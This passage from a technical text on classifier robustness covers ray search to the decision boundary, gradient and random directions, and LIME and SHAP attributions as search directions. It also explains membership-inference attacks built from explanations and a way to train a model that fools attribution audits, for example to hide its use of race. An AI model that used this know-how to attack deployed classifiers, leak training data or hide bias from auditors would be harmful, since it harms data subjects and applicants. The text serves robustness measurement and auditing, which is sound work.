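The attacks described so far spend most of their computation working out which way to move the input. If we fix the direction in advance, we only need to find how far to go. The directional radius is the distance from an input to the first change of class along one fixed direction. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, define it for a direction θ as

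g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ has a different class from x.

Dividing θ by ‖θ‖ gives the direction a length of 1, so λ is the distance travelled, measured in the chosen norm. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that g(θ) is infinite if no point on the ray changes class.

The directional radius is an upper bound on the minimal radius, because the minimal radius is the smallest directional radius over all directions. Measuring a directional radius requires only predicted labels, so it can also be done for boosted decision trees, which are common for tabular data and have no gradient to follow.

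### What bad aim costs

In a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with f(x) > 0, moving a distance t along a direction u of l2 length 1 changes the score to f(x) + t(w·u). The score falls fastest along −w. If α is the angle between u and −w, then w·u = −‖w‖ cos α, and the score reaches zero at

t = f(x) ÷ (‖w‖ cos α) = r(x) ÷ cos α.

If f(x) is negative, the same rule holds with α measured from +w. If α is 90° or more, the ray never meets the boundary, so the directional radius is infinite.

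In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the input (3, 1) has a score of 8 and a minimal l2 radius of 1.6. Lowering only the first feature gives cos α = 3/5 and a directional radius of 2.67. Lowering only the second gives cos α = 4/5 and a directional radius of 2.

Small errors in direction add little to the distance, 1.5% at 10° and 15% at 30°. But the distance is twice the minimum at 60°, 5.8 times at 80°, and 11.5 times at 85°.

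Distances measured along a badly aimed direction can still rank predictions correctly. If the direction is 60° off the shortest path to the boundary for every input, all the distances double and their order stays the same. The angle is the same for every input in a two-class linear classifier when we use one direction for all inputs and reverse it for those on the other side of the boundary. When each input gets its own direction, the angles can differ and the order can change. Suppose prediction A has a radius of 1 and a direction 60° off, while B has a radius of 1.5 and a direction along the shortest path. Their directional radii are 2 and 1.5, so B wrongly appears more fragile than A.

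### Searching along a ray

A ray search has four steps:

1. Choose the sign. The margin rises along its own gradient, so the search goes the opposite way. The loss gradient already points towards a flip. If the sign is unclear, we can search both ways and keep the shorter distance, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) do in *Robustness of classifiers*.
2. Find the furthest valid point. For each feature that moves, divide the room left before its limit by the speed at which it moves. The smallest of these quotients is the longest permitted distance.
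3. Step outwards in equal steps until the class changes. The flip lies between the last two points.
4. Bisect. Test the midpoint of that interval, keep the half whose ends have different classes, and repeat. Reporting the far end of the final interval ensures that the result is a valid upper bound.

Each bisection query halves the uncertainty, so seven queries narrow an interval of 0.1 to less than 0.001. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that reaching a precision of 0.001 usually takes about 20 queries per direction.

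If the search reaches the input limits without changing the predicted class, the directional radius is infinite under those limits. Clipping each feature to its range would let the search continue, but it bends the path, so the result no longer belongs to the chosen direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier methods that clipped sets of perpendicular directions, and found that on 100 images of handwritten digits, no pair was still perpendicular after clipping.

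### Flips that bisection misses

Bisection finds a change of class, but not necessarily the first one. Suppose the class along a ray flips at a distance of 0.3, changes back at 0.6 and flips again at 1.2. If we start with the interval from 0 to 2, the midpoint at 1 has the original class, so bisection discards everything below 1. It then returns 1.2, which is four times the directional radius of 0.3.

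Searching outwards in steps of 0.25 finds a flipped point at 0.5, and bisection between 0.25 and 0.5 then returns 0.3. Steps of 1 would miss the first flip. The steps are only sure to catch it if they are shorter than the interval over which the class differs, and we rarely know that length in advance. *Sign-OPT* (2019) notes that binary search alone works only in a small local region and that elsewhere it needs a fine-grained search first.

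Brau and colleagues use fewer queries. They test a far point, then half that distance, a quarter and so on, and start bisecting from the smallest tested distance at which the class flips. In the example, they would test 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and start from 0.5. But the points they test are widely spaced at larger distances. If the class changed back at 0.45 instead of 0.6, none of these points would fall in the stretch where the class is flipped.

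Some training methods produce such stretches, including training on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity changes of 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the data, its accuracy against FGSM suddenly rose while its accuracy against a multi-step attack collapsed. A new boundary had formed along the FGSM direction, so small steps flipped the class more effectively than the full step. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distortion in another network trained with FGSM.

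A single test at the full step would therefore label many of these predictions stable when they are fragile. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe other researchers' remedy, which searches during training for the smallest fraction of the full step that flips the class. Multiplying this fraction by the step size gives the radius along the FGSM direction.

### The gradient direction

The natural direction to try is −g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the margin at the input, because it lowers the margin fastest per unit of l2 distance near the input. The margin initially falls by ‖g‖ per unit of distance. If that rate stayed constant, the prediction would flip at a distance equal to the normalised margin. The ray search measures the actual distance to the flip along this direction.

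Under the l-infinity norm, the best direction uses only the signs of the gradient, because moving any feature by less than the maximum allowed reduces the margin by less. With g = (3, 4), the direction (−1, −1) lowers the margin by 7 per unit. Scaling the gradient to l-infinity size 1 and reversing its sign gives (−0.75, −1), which lowers the margin by only 6.25.

The gap can be much larger with many features. If one slope is 1 and 9,999 others are 0.01, moving along the gradient's signs lowers the margin by about 101 per unit of l-infinity distance, while moving along the scaled gradient lowers it by only about 2. FGSM uses signs for this reason. *RayS* (2020) searches for a good l-infinity direction without gradients, considering only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. In its simplest version, it reverses one entry at a time and keeps the change if the directional radius shrinks.

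The choice between the margin gradient and the loss gradient can also affect the direction. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so decreasing the margin and increasing the loss follow the same ray. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and may not point towards any one rival's boundary.

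### When the boundary curves

Suppose the margin is m = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² and the input is the origin. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so the gradient ray runs along the x₁ axis, where the margin is 1 − x₁ and the class flips at a distance of 1. The normalised margin is also 1. Both estimates are too large, because the minimal Euclidean radius is √7/4 ≈ 0.66.

On the boundary, x₂² = (1 − x₁)/2, so the squared distance from the origin is x₁² + (1 − x₁)/2. This is smallest at x₁ = 0.25, where x₂ is about 0.61 or −0.61. The shortest distance to a flip is therefore 0.66, and the distance along the gradient ray is 51% larger. The gradient doesn't point toward either of these nearest points because the slope in x₂ is zero at the origin and only grows as x₂ moves away from zero.

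This error can reverse a ranking. If a second input has a flat boundary at a distance of 0.8, its gradient-ray distance is also 0.8. Ranking by gradient-ray distance would place it as more fragile than the origin, although its minimal radius is larger.

Repeated gradient steps can do better because they recompute the direction as the slopes change. If they start exactly at the origin, they also stay on the x₁ axis, because the slope in x₂ is zero everywhere on that axis. But at (0, 0.1), a slight random displacement from the origin, the gradient is (−1, −0.4). A straight ray from there in the downhill direction reaches the boundary 0.80 from the origin. Very small steps that follow the changing gradient turn towards x₂ and reach the boundary 0.68 from the origin, 3% above the minimum.

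On real networks, taking repeated steps usually finds a shorter distance than searching along the gradient ray, but not always. In tests by Brau and colleagues, the average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.48 for the gradient ray and 0.35 for DeepFool, which takes repeated steps. DeepFool's average was also shorter on clothing images and traffic signs, but on handwritten digits it was 1.53, compared with 1.47 for the ray. One possible reason is that DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary, while the ray search bisects back to the crossing.

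The cosine rule also explains the guarantee that Brau and colleagues give for the gradient ray near the boundary. They let the boundary deviate from flat by up to a fraction β of the minimal radius r, so a ray that is off by an angle α travels at most (1 + β)r/cos α before crossing it. They set β = cos 2α, which simplifies this limit to 2r cos α. Their factor of about 1.46 corresponds to an angle of 43° and a β of 0.07. The theorem covers only angles below 45°, so it gives no guarantee in the curved example, where the gradient is 68° off.

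### Choosing the class to aim at

With many classes, each rival class has its own gradient direction, and the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. Dividing each rival's margin by the norm of that margin's gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the rival's boundary, which helps to choose among the directions.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses this ratio to choose which classes to target. MALT calculates the ratio for the 100 classes with the highest scores, then runs a multi-step attack targeting the nine with the smallest ratios. AutoAttack instead targets the nine rival classes with the highest scores. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

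On nine networks trained to resist attacks, MALT flipped every image that AutoAttack flipped. On eight of those networks it flipped a few more, raising the share of flipped images by at most 0.07 percentage points. MALT was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, but most of the speedup comes from running one kind of attack instead of AutoAttack's four. To isolate the effect of the targets, Melamed and colleagues ran the same attack on one ImageNet network with MALT's nine targets and with the nine highest-scoring rivals. The network still classified 59.84% of images correctly with MALT's targets and 59.94% with the highest-scoring rivals.

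This small gain may understate the ratio's value for measuring radii. With nine attempts, the nearest class only has to be among those tried, but a single ray has to be aimed at that class.

The ratio is reliable only if the gradients change little on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues tested this by moving images up to 4/255 or 8/255 in l-infinity distance and comparing the gradients before and after. The gradients changed very little along random directions, but more along the gradient direction, where small changes accumulated. A test with random directions would therefore overstate the gradient ray's reliability.

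### Random directions

The decision boundary is usually much farther away along a random direction than along the gradient. In an input space with d features, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. By the cosine rule, the radius along a random direction is therefore about √d times the minimal radius. Input images for ImageNet networks have about 150,000 features, which makes the radius nearly 400 times as large.

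Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general version. The smallest flip within a random subspace of m dimensions is at about √(d/m) times the minimal radius. A subspace with only 1% of the dimensions therefore contains a flip at about ten times the minimal radius. The result holds only up to constant factors that vary with the random subspace, and for nonlinear classifiers it requires the boundary to curve little relative to its distance from the input.

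They tested the rule on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input's dimensions. The measured distances were on average 0% to 10% above the prediction. Even the smallest subspaces had several dimensions for the digit images and more than a thousand for the ImageNet photographs, so the table gives little evidence about single random directions.

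The distance along a single random direction ranks inputs poorly by radius, even when the √d rule holds on average. The cosine roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, so a search both ways along the line gives distances below 0.6√d times the minimal radius for a tenth of directions and above 8√d times it for another tenth. Drawing a new direction for each input therefore adds a random factor that often varies more than tenfold, which can hide real differences in radius. Combining many directions reduces this noise, but the summary statistic must tolerate infinite distances, as the median does.

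Input limits make the problem worse. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 features and a minimal radius of 0.28, the rule predicts a flip at a distance of about 15.5. At that distance, a typical pixel has changed by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many pixels are likely to be out of range. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates how much the distance to the boundary depends on direction. Around the same image, the boundary looks highly curved in some two-dimensional slices, flat in others, and very far away in a slice through two random directions.

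### Between the near directions

Random directions rarely lead to a nearby flip, but an input can still have many directions that do. Paiton and colleagues studied these directions using 100 CIFAR-10 images and two network designs, each with and without adversarial training. For each image, they searched for the nearest flip, then for the nearest flip in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The later flips had to stay within the pixel limits.

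Their accuracy figures imply that, for a normally trained network, the first direction flipped 98 of the 100 images within an l2 distance of 0.25, and the tenth flipped 89. For the adversarially trained network, the first direction flipped only 12 images within 0.25 and the tenth flipped none, but within a distance of 2 they flipped 97 and 81. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away, though many directions still led to it.

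Paiton and colleagues then measured the distance to the boundary along directions between these. They drew 100 random combinations of the first few directions, found the boundary along each by bisection, and repeated this with more directions, up to all 50. The distances grew smoothly and ever more slowly as the subspace spanned by the directions grew, although in a few cases the boundary lay much further away between two of these directions than along either. So an imperfectly aimed ray can still give a distance close to the minimum, provided its error stays within this subspace.

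The measurements probably understate the distances. Paiton and colleagues kept only boundary points within the pixel limits, which left out up to 60% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The omitted points are likely to include many of the furthest. However, bisection may have missed some earlier flips, which would make the measured distances too large.

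They also measured the curvature of the boundary for 50 of the images and ten directions per image. At every point, the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. For the normally trained network, the average curvature was usually negative, so the boundary bent away from the input on average. A badly aimed ray has to travel further than the cosine rule predicts where the boundary bends away from the input, and less far where it bends towards the input, as in the example with m = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂².

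Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so the cosine rule should be more accurate for adversarially trained networks, and the radius along the gradient ray should be closer to the minimal radius. Paiton and colleagues did not test gradient rays, however. The choice of rival class may matter more after adversarial training, because on the smaller network it increased the variety of classes found near the images for eight of the ten original classes.

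The curvature was also stronger among the near directions than in random subspaces, where the difference between the two kinds of training was smaller. Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule in random subspaces, which may be why it fitted so well. A boundary can look flat in such subspaces and still curve sharply in the directions that lead to the nearest label changes.

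## LIME and SHAP attributions as search directions

Gradient rays don't work for boosted trees, whose output is constant between splits, or for models that can only be queried. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, still supply a direction in these cases because they need only the classifier's outputs. LIME coefficients estimate slopes, while SHAP values measure contributions relative to a baseline, and this difference affects how good the direction is.

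### How LIME computes its coefficients

For an input x with numerical features, LIME runs the classifier on altered copies of x, often several thousand, and records its output for each one, usually the probability of the class predicted for x. It then finds the linear function g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, plus a penalty for the complexity of g. Here f(z) is the classifier's output on z, and the weight π(z) decreases as z gets farther from x.

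Standard tabular LIME rescales the features before fitting g, so each coefficient of g is a slope per standard deviation of a feature, not per year of age or dollar of income.

For images, LIME usually hides whole segments of the picture instead of adjusting pixel values, so each coefficient estimates the effect of hiding one segment. The coefficients suggest which segments to change, but do not give a slope for individual pixels.

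### How KernelSHAP computes its values

KernelSHAP simulates removing a feature by replacing its value with the one in a baseline input, or averages the output over several baseline inputs. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all others take baseline values. The SHAP value of feature i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the features can be added, where S is the set of features added before i.

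A set of d features has 2^d subsets, so exact calculation quickly becomes too slow as d grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features for a general model. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in polynomial time.

KernelSHAP obtains the same values from a regression. It describes each set by a mask of ones and zeros, and fits a constant plus one coefficient per feature to the outputs v(S). A mask that keeps k of the d features has the weight

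(d − 1) ÷ [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, masks that keep one or three features weigh 1/4 each, and masks that keep two weigh 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit must match both outputs exactly. The coefficients therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. If the regression uses every mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP samples a small share of the masks, which adds random error.

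The linear classifier from earlier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, gives the input (3, 1) a score of 8 and a baseline of (0, 1) a score of −1. Masks that keep the first feature produce (3, 1) and masks that drop it produce (0, 1), whether or not they keep the second feature. The SHAP values are therefore (9, 0). The second feature gets zero, although it has the steeper slope, because its actual value equals its baseline value.

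### Turning an attribution into a direction

The simplest method is to reverse the attribution's signs, scale it to length 1 and search along the resulting direction. The table applies this method to the example, where the minimal l2 radius is 1.6 and there are no input limits.

| Attribution | Numbers | Directional radius |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, converted to original units | (3, 4) | 1.60 |
| Signs of the LIME coefficients only | (1, 1) | 1.62 |
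| LIME, not converted | (6, 2) | 1.95 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (9, 4) | 1.83 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 1) | (9, 0) | 2.67 |
| SHAP, baseline (4, 0) | (−3, 4) | 5.71 |

The LIME rows assume that LIME fits the score itself and that the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Increasing the first feature by one standard deviation raises the score by 3 × 2 = 6, and doing the same for the second raises it by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so LIME returns (6, 2). Searching along (6, 2) in the original units gives a distance 22% above the minimum. Dividing each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation recovers (3, 4) and the correct radius.

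If the radius is measured in standard deviations, the coefficients need no conversion and give the shortest path, of length 8/√40 ≈ 1.26. The error comes from mixing the two sets of units.

Rescaling a feature by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of its coefficient, so a direction made of signs alone avoids the problem. Only the signs matter for l-infinity changes, so (6, 2) gives the same correct radius of 1.14 as (3, 4).

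The SHAP rows use the same classifier and input and differ only in the baseline. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its slope times its distance from the baseline. SHAP therefore gives the ideal l2 direction only if every feature with a non-zero slope is equally far above its baseline value, as with the baseline (2, 0).

A SHAP value can have the opposite sign from the slope. With the baseline (4, 0), the first feature's SHAP value is −3, because the feature is at 3, below its baseline of 4, and lowering it lowers the score. Moving each feature against the sign of its SHAP value therefore increases the first feature, which raises the score, while the change in the second feature lowers it. It is safer to move only the features with positive SHAP values, towards their baselines and past them if necessary. Here only the second feature moves, and the distance is 2.

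Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from the baseline also helps, since a SHAP value of 9 at a distance of 3 gives the slope of 3. This fails for a feature at its baseline value, where the quotient is 0/0. In a nonlinear model, the quotient is an average slope between the baseline and the input, which may be quite different from the slope on the way to the nearest boundary.

Correlated features can also make SHAP values a less efficient search direction. Instead of inserting baseline values, some versions of SHAP average the output over the values that the missing features tend to take given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. Suppose a model's score is 1 + x₁, so it does not depend on x₂, but the two features are jointly normal with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For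 the input (1, 1), averaging gives SHAP values of (0.6, 0.4), because x₂ carries information about x₁. Changing x₂ has no effect on the decision, so a search along this direction goes 20% further than necessary to reach the decision boundary.

SHAP compares the input with a distant baseline, which can also be an advantage. A gradient is zero wherever the output is flat, even if a slightly larger change would flip the decision. SHAP can still identify features that affect the decision in such regions.

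### LIME as a smoothed gradient

LIME can also smooth out small irregularities in the classifier. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) compared a simplified LIME, called C-LIME, with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an input. C-LIME draws its copies from a normal distribution centred on the input and omits LIME's distance weights, complexity penalty and sorting of features into bins. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same attribution on average if both use the same normal distribution.

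The proof calculates each attribution separately. When every feature has the same standard deviation σ, the least-squares coefficient of a feature is its covariance with the classifier's output, divided by σ². Stein's lemma shows that the average gradient over normally distributed copies equals the same quantity.

Sarpong and Commey explain that this average gradient is also the exact gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output at each point is the average of the original classifier's outputs over a cloud of nearby points. C-LIME therefore gives the steepest direction of the blurred classifier, which may not be a good direction for the original. Some versions of SmoothGrad average absolute values to make clearer pictures. The result is no longer the gradient of the blurred classifier, and it lacks the signs that a search direction needs.

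Blurring helps when the output has small ripples. Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁ + 0.05 sin(40x₂) and the input is the origin. The ripple barely moves the boundary, and the minimal radius is 0.95. But the gradient at the origin is (−1, 2), so the gradient ray mostly follows x₂ and doesn't cross the boundary until a distance of 2.14. C-LIME with σ = 0.1 averages over several ripples, which shrinks the slope in x₂ from 2 to about 0.0007, so its ray crosses the boundary at 1.00.

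Blurring does not improve the search direction in the earlier curved example, where the margin is 1 − x₁ − 2x₂². The slope in x₂ is positive on one side of the origin and equally negative on the other, so it averages to zero for every σ. C-LIME therefore returns the gradient direction, along which the boundary is at distance 1, while the minimal radius is 0.66.

For boosted trees, SmoothGrad and C-LIME no longer agree. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so SmoothGrad returns zeros. C-LIME's coefficients still equal the slopes of the blurred model because they depend only on the model's outputs. This makes LIME a natural source of search directions for tree models.

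### Sampling noise

C-LIME and SmoothGrad are equal on average, but a single run of either method has random error. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. For SmoothGrad, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of features d. For C-LIME, it grows roughly as d times that logarithm, because each query returns only one number, while a gradient contains d. For both, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the theoretical bounds, but SmoothGrad still converged faster.

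A rough calculation shows what the noise does to a ray. Let R² be the share of the variation in the outputs that the best linear fit explains, and let n be the number of samples. If the rest of the variation behaves like independent noise, plain least squares is off by an angle α with

tan α ≈ √(d/(n − d)) × √((1 − R²)/R²).

With 600 features, 5,000 samples and an R² of 0.5, the angle is about 20° and the ray is 7% too long. If the R² falls to 0.1, the angle grows to 48° and the ray is 49% too long. The fit's R² is therefore worth reporting with any distance measured along a LIME direction.

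If there are more features than samples, least squares has no unique solution, so the result depends partly on the complexity penalty or on how the software selects features. Selecting a few features also sets all other entries of the direction to zero. In the linear example, keeping only the larger of the coefficients (6, 2) selects the first feature and gives a distance of 2.67. Keeping only the larger of the converted coefficients (3, 4) selects the second feature and gives a distance of 2.

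### Neighbourhood width

A narrow neighbourhood may contain no information about the boundary. Suppose a tree's output changes only at a split one unit away from the input. With σ = 0.2, about three in ten million copies cross the split, so a typical run of 5,000 copies returns zero for every feature. With σ = 0.5, about 2% cross it, which is enough to identify the right feature.

A wide neighbourhood can mix slopes that point in different directions. Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁ − |x₂ − 0.2|, which peaks at x₂ = 0.2 for any fixed x₁, and the input is again the origin. The shortest route to the boundary has length 0.57 and raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts. C-LIME's direction follows this route when σ = 0.05. When σ = 1, many of the perturbed copies lie on the other side of the peak, where the slope in x₂ is reversed. The coefficient for x₂ then drops from 1 to 0.16, and the distance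 to the boundary along C-LIME's direction rises to 0.70.

Wider neighbourhoods make the attributions more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that C-LIME's expected attribution changes by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where M is the largest gradient norm of the classifier and σ sets the neighbourhood's width. However, a stable attribution can still be a poor direction in which to search for the nearest adversarial example.

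No single width suits every input. The best width is probably comparable to the distance to the boundary, which is unknown at the start. One practical remedy is to run LIME with several widths, search along each resulting direction and keep the shortest distance to the boundary.

### Features sorted into bins

LIME's standard software sorts continuous features into bins before fitting, as Agarwal and colleagues note. The coefficient for income then compares copies in the input's income bin with copies in other bins. A positive coefficient means that leaving the bin tends to lower the predicted probability, but it does not show whether income should go up or down.

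The result therefore needs a sign for each feature before it can serve as a search direction. Testing each feature in both directions takes two queries per feature, but it can miss effects that appear only when features change together. Turning off the binning is simpler and makes the coefficients slopes again.

### Models built to mislead

According to Sarpong and Commey, previous research has shown that manipulation can produce almost any attribution while barely changing the predictions. LIME and KernelSHAP are vulnerable to this because they query combinations of values that rarely occur in real data, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. A lender who wants to hide a model's use of race could train it to ignore race on such inputs. The attributions would then hide the model's use of race on real applicants.

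A ray search offers some protection against misleading attributions because it checks the classifier's decisions. A misleading attribution can make the measured distance too long or leave the search without a flip, but it can't produce a false upper bound on the minimal radius. In an audit, it makes sense to compare the LIME or SHAP ray with one from another source, such as HopSkipJump.

### The surrogate's own distance formula

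LIME's linear model has a boundary of its own, so it is tempting to skip the ray search and calculate the distance to that boundary. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, do this with the formula

distance = |surrogate output − 0.5| ÷ l2 norm of the coefficients.

The formula for the distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary can be applied to LIME's linear model in place of the real classifier, using the linear model's value at the input as the output. This gives a distance in LIME's rescaled units. Without querying the classifier to check whether a flip exists at that distance, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the minimal radius.

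The formula is especially inaccurate for confident predictions. Suppose the linear classifier in the example converts its score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At a score of 8 the probability is 0.9997, and the curve is nearly flat. A C-LIME fit in a very small neighbourhood gives tiny slopes, so the formula returns a distance of about 298, although the minimal radius is 1.6. With σ = 1.6, many copies reach the steep part of the curve, and the distance falls to 2.2. C-LIME's direction is correct in both cases, so a ray search would find 1.6. Fitting LIME to the score instead of the probability also gives 1.6.

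Using 0.5 as the threshold causes a separate problem with more than two classes. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the classifier predicts the first class even though its probability is below 0.5. The formula treats this input as already past the boundary, and the absolute value turns the result into an ordinary positive distance.

The surrogate distance can't serve as a lower bound on the radius either. Such a bound requires the steepest slope in the region, but LIME's coefficients are averages of slopes, so dividing the surrogate's output by their norm tends to give too large a number. In the curved example, a C-LIME fit to the margin with σ = 0.1 has an output of 0.98 at the origin and a coefficient norm of 1, so the surrogate distance is 0.98, well above the true radius of 0.66.

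### What the membership results show

Hamdache and colleagues used the formula for membership inference, guessing whether a record was in a model's training data. Earlier work had suggested that training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary than other records. For each record, they requested one explanation, calculated the distance to the boundary and compared it with a threshold. They set the threshold using a small group of records whose membership was known, and about 30 were enough.

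The experiments used neural networks trained on shopping records (Purchase-100), location data (Location) and hospital records (Texas-100). With LIME, the attack was correct for 85%, 71% and 64% of records. A simpler rule, which classifies a record as a training-set member whenever the classifier labels it correctly, was correct for 69%, 66% and 65%. The LIME attack therefore beat this rule by 16 percentage points on Purchase-100 and 5 on Location, but did not beat it on Texas-100. Texas-100 has 6,170 features, more than the 5,000 samples that LIME draws by default, which may partly explain the weak result.

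The same study tested three methods that return a counterfactual, an altered record that the classifier puts in a different class. Wachter's method searches for one by optimisation. NICE copies values into the original record from the nearest real record with another label. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the original until the classifier puts one in a different class. The distance to a counterfactual is an upper bound on the minimal radius. The table gives the AUROC for telling members from non-members.

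| Distance | Purchase-100 | Location | Texas-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME surrogate | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.688 |
| NICE | 0.916 | 0.812 | 0.676 |
| Wachter | 0.967 | 0.847 | 0.798 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.976 | 0.871 | 0.881 |

On Purchase-100, the LIME and counterfactual results come from networks with different amounts of training data, so that column isn't an exact comparison.

A method that detects membership better doesn't necessarily estimate the radius better. Growing Spheres had the highest AUROC on all three datasets, but the label changes it finds seem to be much further from the input than Wachter's. Hamdache and colleagues put the distance threshold between members and non-members at 6.4 for Growing Spheres and 1.9 for Wachter on Purchase-100, and at 23.6 and 2.8 on Texas-100. Growing Spheres samples directions at random, which tends to overestimate distances in high dimensions.

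Two experiments on photographs give more reason for caution. SEDC blurs parts of an image until the class changes, while DiVE edits the image with a generative model. On the same CIFAR-10 network, members had larger distances than non-members under SEDC but smaller distances under DiVE. The attack worked with both methods because it learns from the known records which side of the threshold indicates membership, so it would work even if a proxy ranked distances backwards.

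LIME's signal might also come from confidence. Networks are often more confident on their training data, which raises the numerator of the formula. Hamdache and colleagues did not compare the LIME distances with distances measured by an attack, so their results don't show how well the formula tracks the radius. This would be easy to test on the same records by calculating the rank correlation between the formula's output and the smallest distance found by several attacks.

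### Attacks that use attributions

Several attacks use attributions to help choose which features to change, but use another procedure to choose how to change them. The success of these attacks is therefore only indirect evidence of how well attributions work as search directions.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) selected the top 5% of pixels in each image by attribution and let a multi-step gradient attack change only those pixels. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and two image networks, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. Their own attribution method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the network's output, while most of the others they tested measure sensitivity to small changes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

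| Source of the pixels | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| Gradient × input | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% |

Pixels from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the input, were the easiest to exploit on both networks. SEAMS pixels were the hardest, tied with SmoothGrad on DeiT-III-B/16. This fits the idea that the pixels sufficient for a prediction differ from the pixels it is most sensitive to.

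Some of the gaps are small, however. The percentages match counts out of 81 and 85 images, so SEAMS and LeGrad differ by only four images on ViT-B/16. The comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen pixels, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the attributions. By the rule for random subspaces, even a random 5% of the dimensions should contain a flip at about 4.5 times the minimal l2 radius. LIME and SHAP were not tested.

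*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP in an attack on tabular classifiers that needs only predicted labels. The attack picks features at random, favouring those with large absolute SHAP values, and changes them by random amounts until the label flips. It then bisects back to the boundary and moves features one at a time towards their original values. Across eight models and five datasets, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases within ten iterations.

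These figures provide little evidence about the quality of SHAP directions. The attack does not use the signs of the SHAP values, and Kazoom and colleagues do not report a version that chooses features at random instead of by SHAP ranking. They also tabulate success rates rather than the sizes of the changes, and almost any direction succeeds if the change is large enough.

Their measure of distance multiplies each feature's squared change by the feature's absolute SHAP value, so changing a feature with a SHAP value of zero adds nothing to the distance. In the linear example with SHAP values of (9, 0), lowering the second feature by just over 2 flips the decision at a distance of zero. A small distance in this measure therefore doesn't imply a small minimal radius.

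EG-Booster uses only the signs of an attribution from a method such as LIME or SHAP. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *EG-Booster*, designed it to improve the output of an existing attack in two stages:

1. For each feature with a negative attribution, it restores the original value, unless this would undo a successful flip.
2. If the decision still hasn't flipped, it makes small random changes to features with positive attributions, within the original size limit.

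Amich and Eshete combined EG-Booster with seven attacks. The attack success rate rose by an average of 28.78% on a standard network for handwritten digits, 6.23% on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 5.41% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

Some gain was to be expected, because EG-Booster keeps every flip that the first attack found and makes extra attempts when that attack fails. A fair test of the attributions would compare it with a version that makes the same number of attempts using random signs. The first stage is useful for estimating the radius in any case, because removing unnecessary changes makes a successful attack smaller and so tightens the upper bound. In one example, it removed 7% of the changes to a digit without losing the flip.

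Using only the signs also makes the method more stable. Repeated runs of LIME or SHAP often give somewhat different magnitudes, but Amich and Eshete argue that the signs rarely change. How far the resulting distance exceeds the minimum depends on the norm and on how unequal the slopes are. In the linear example, using only the signs gives an l2 distance 1% above the minimum. If one slope is 1 and 9,999 others are 0.01, the distance is 40% above the minimum.

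### Alignment after robust training

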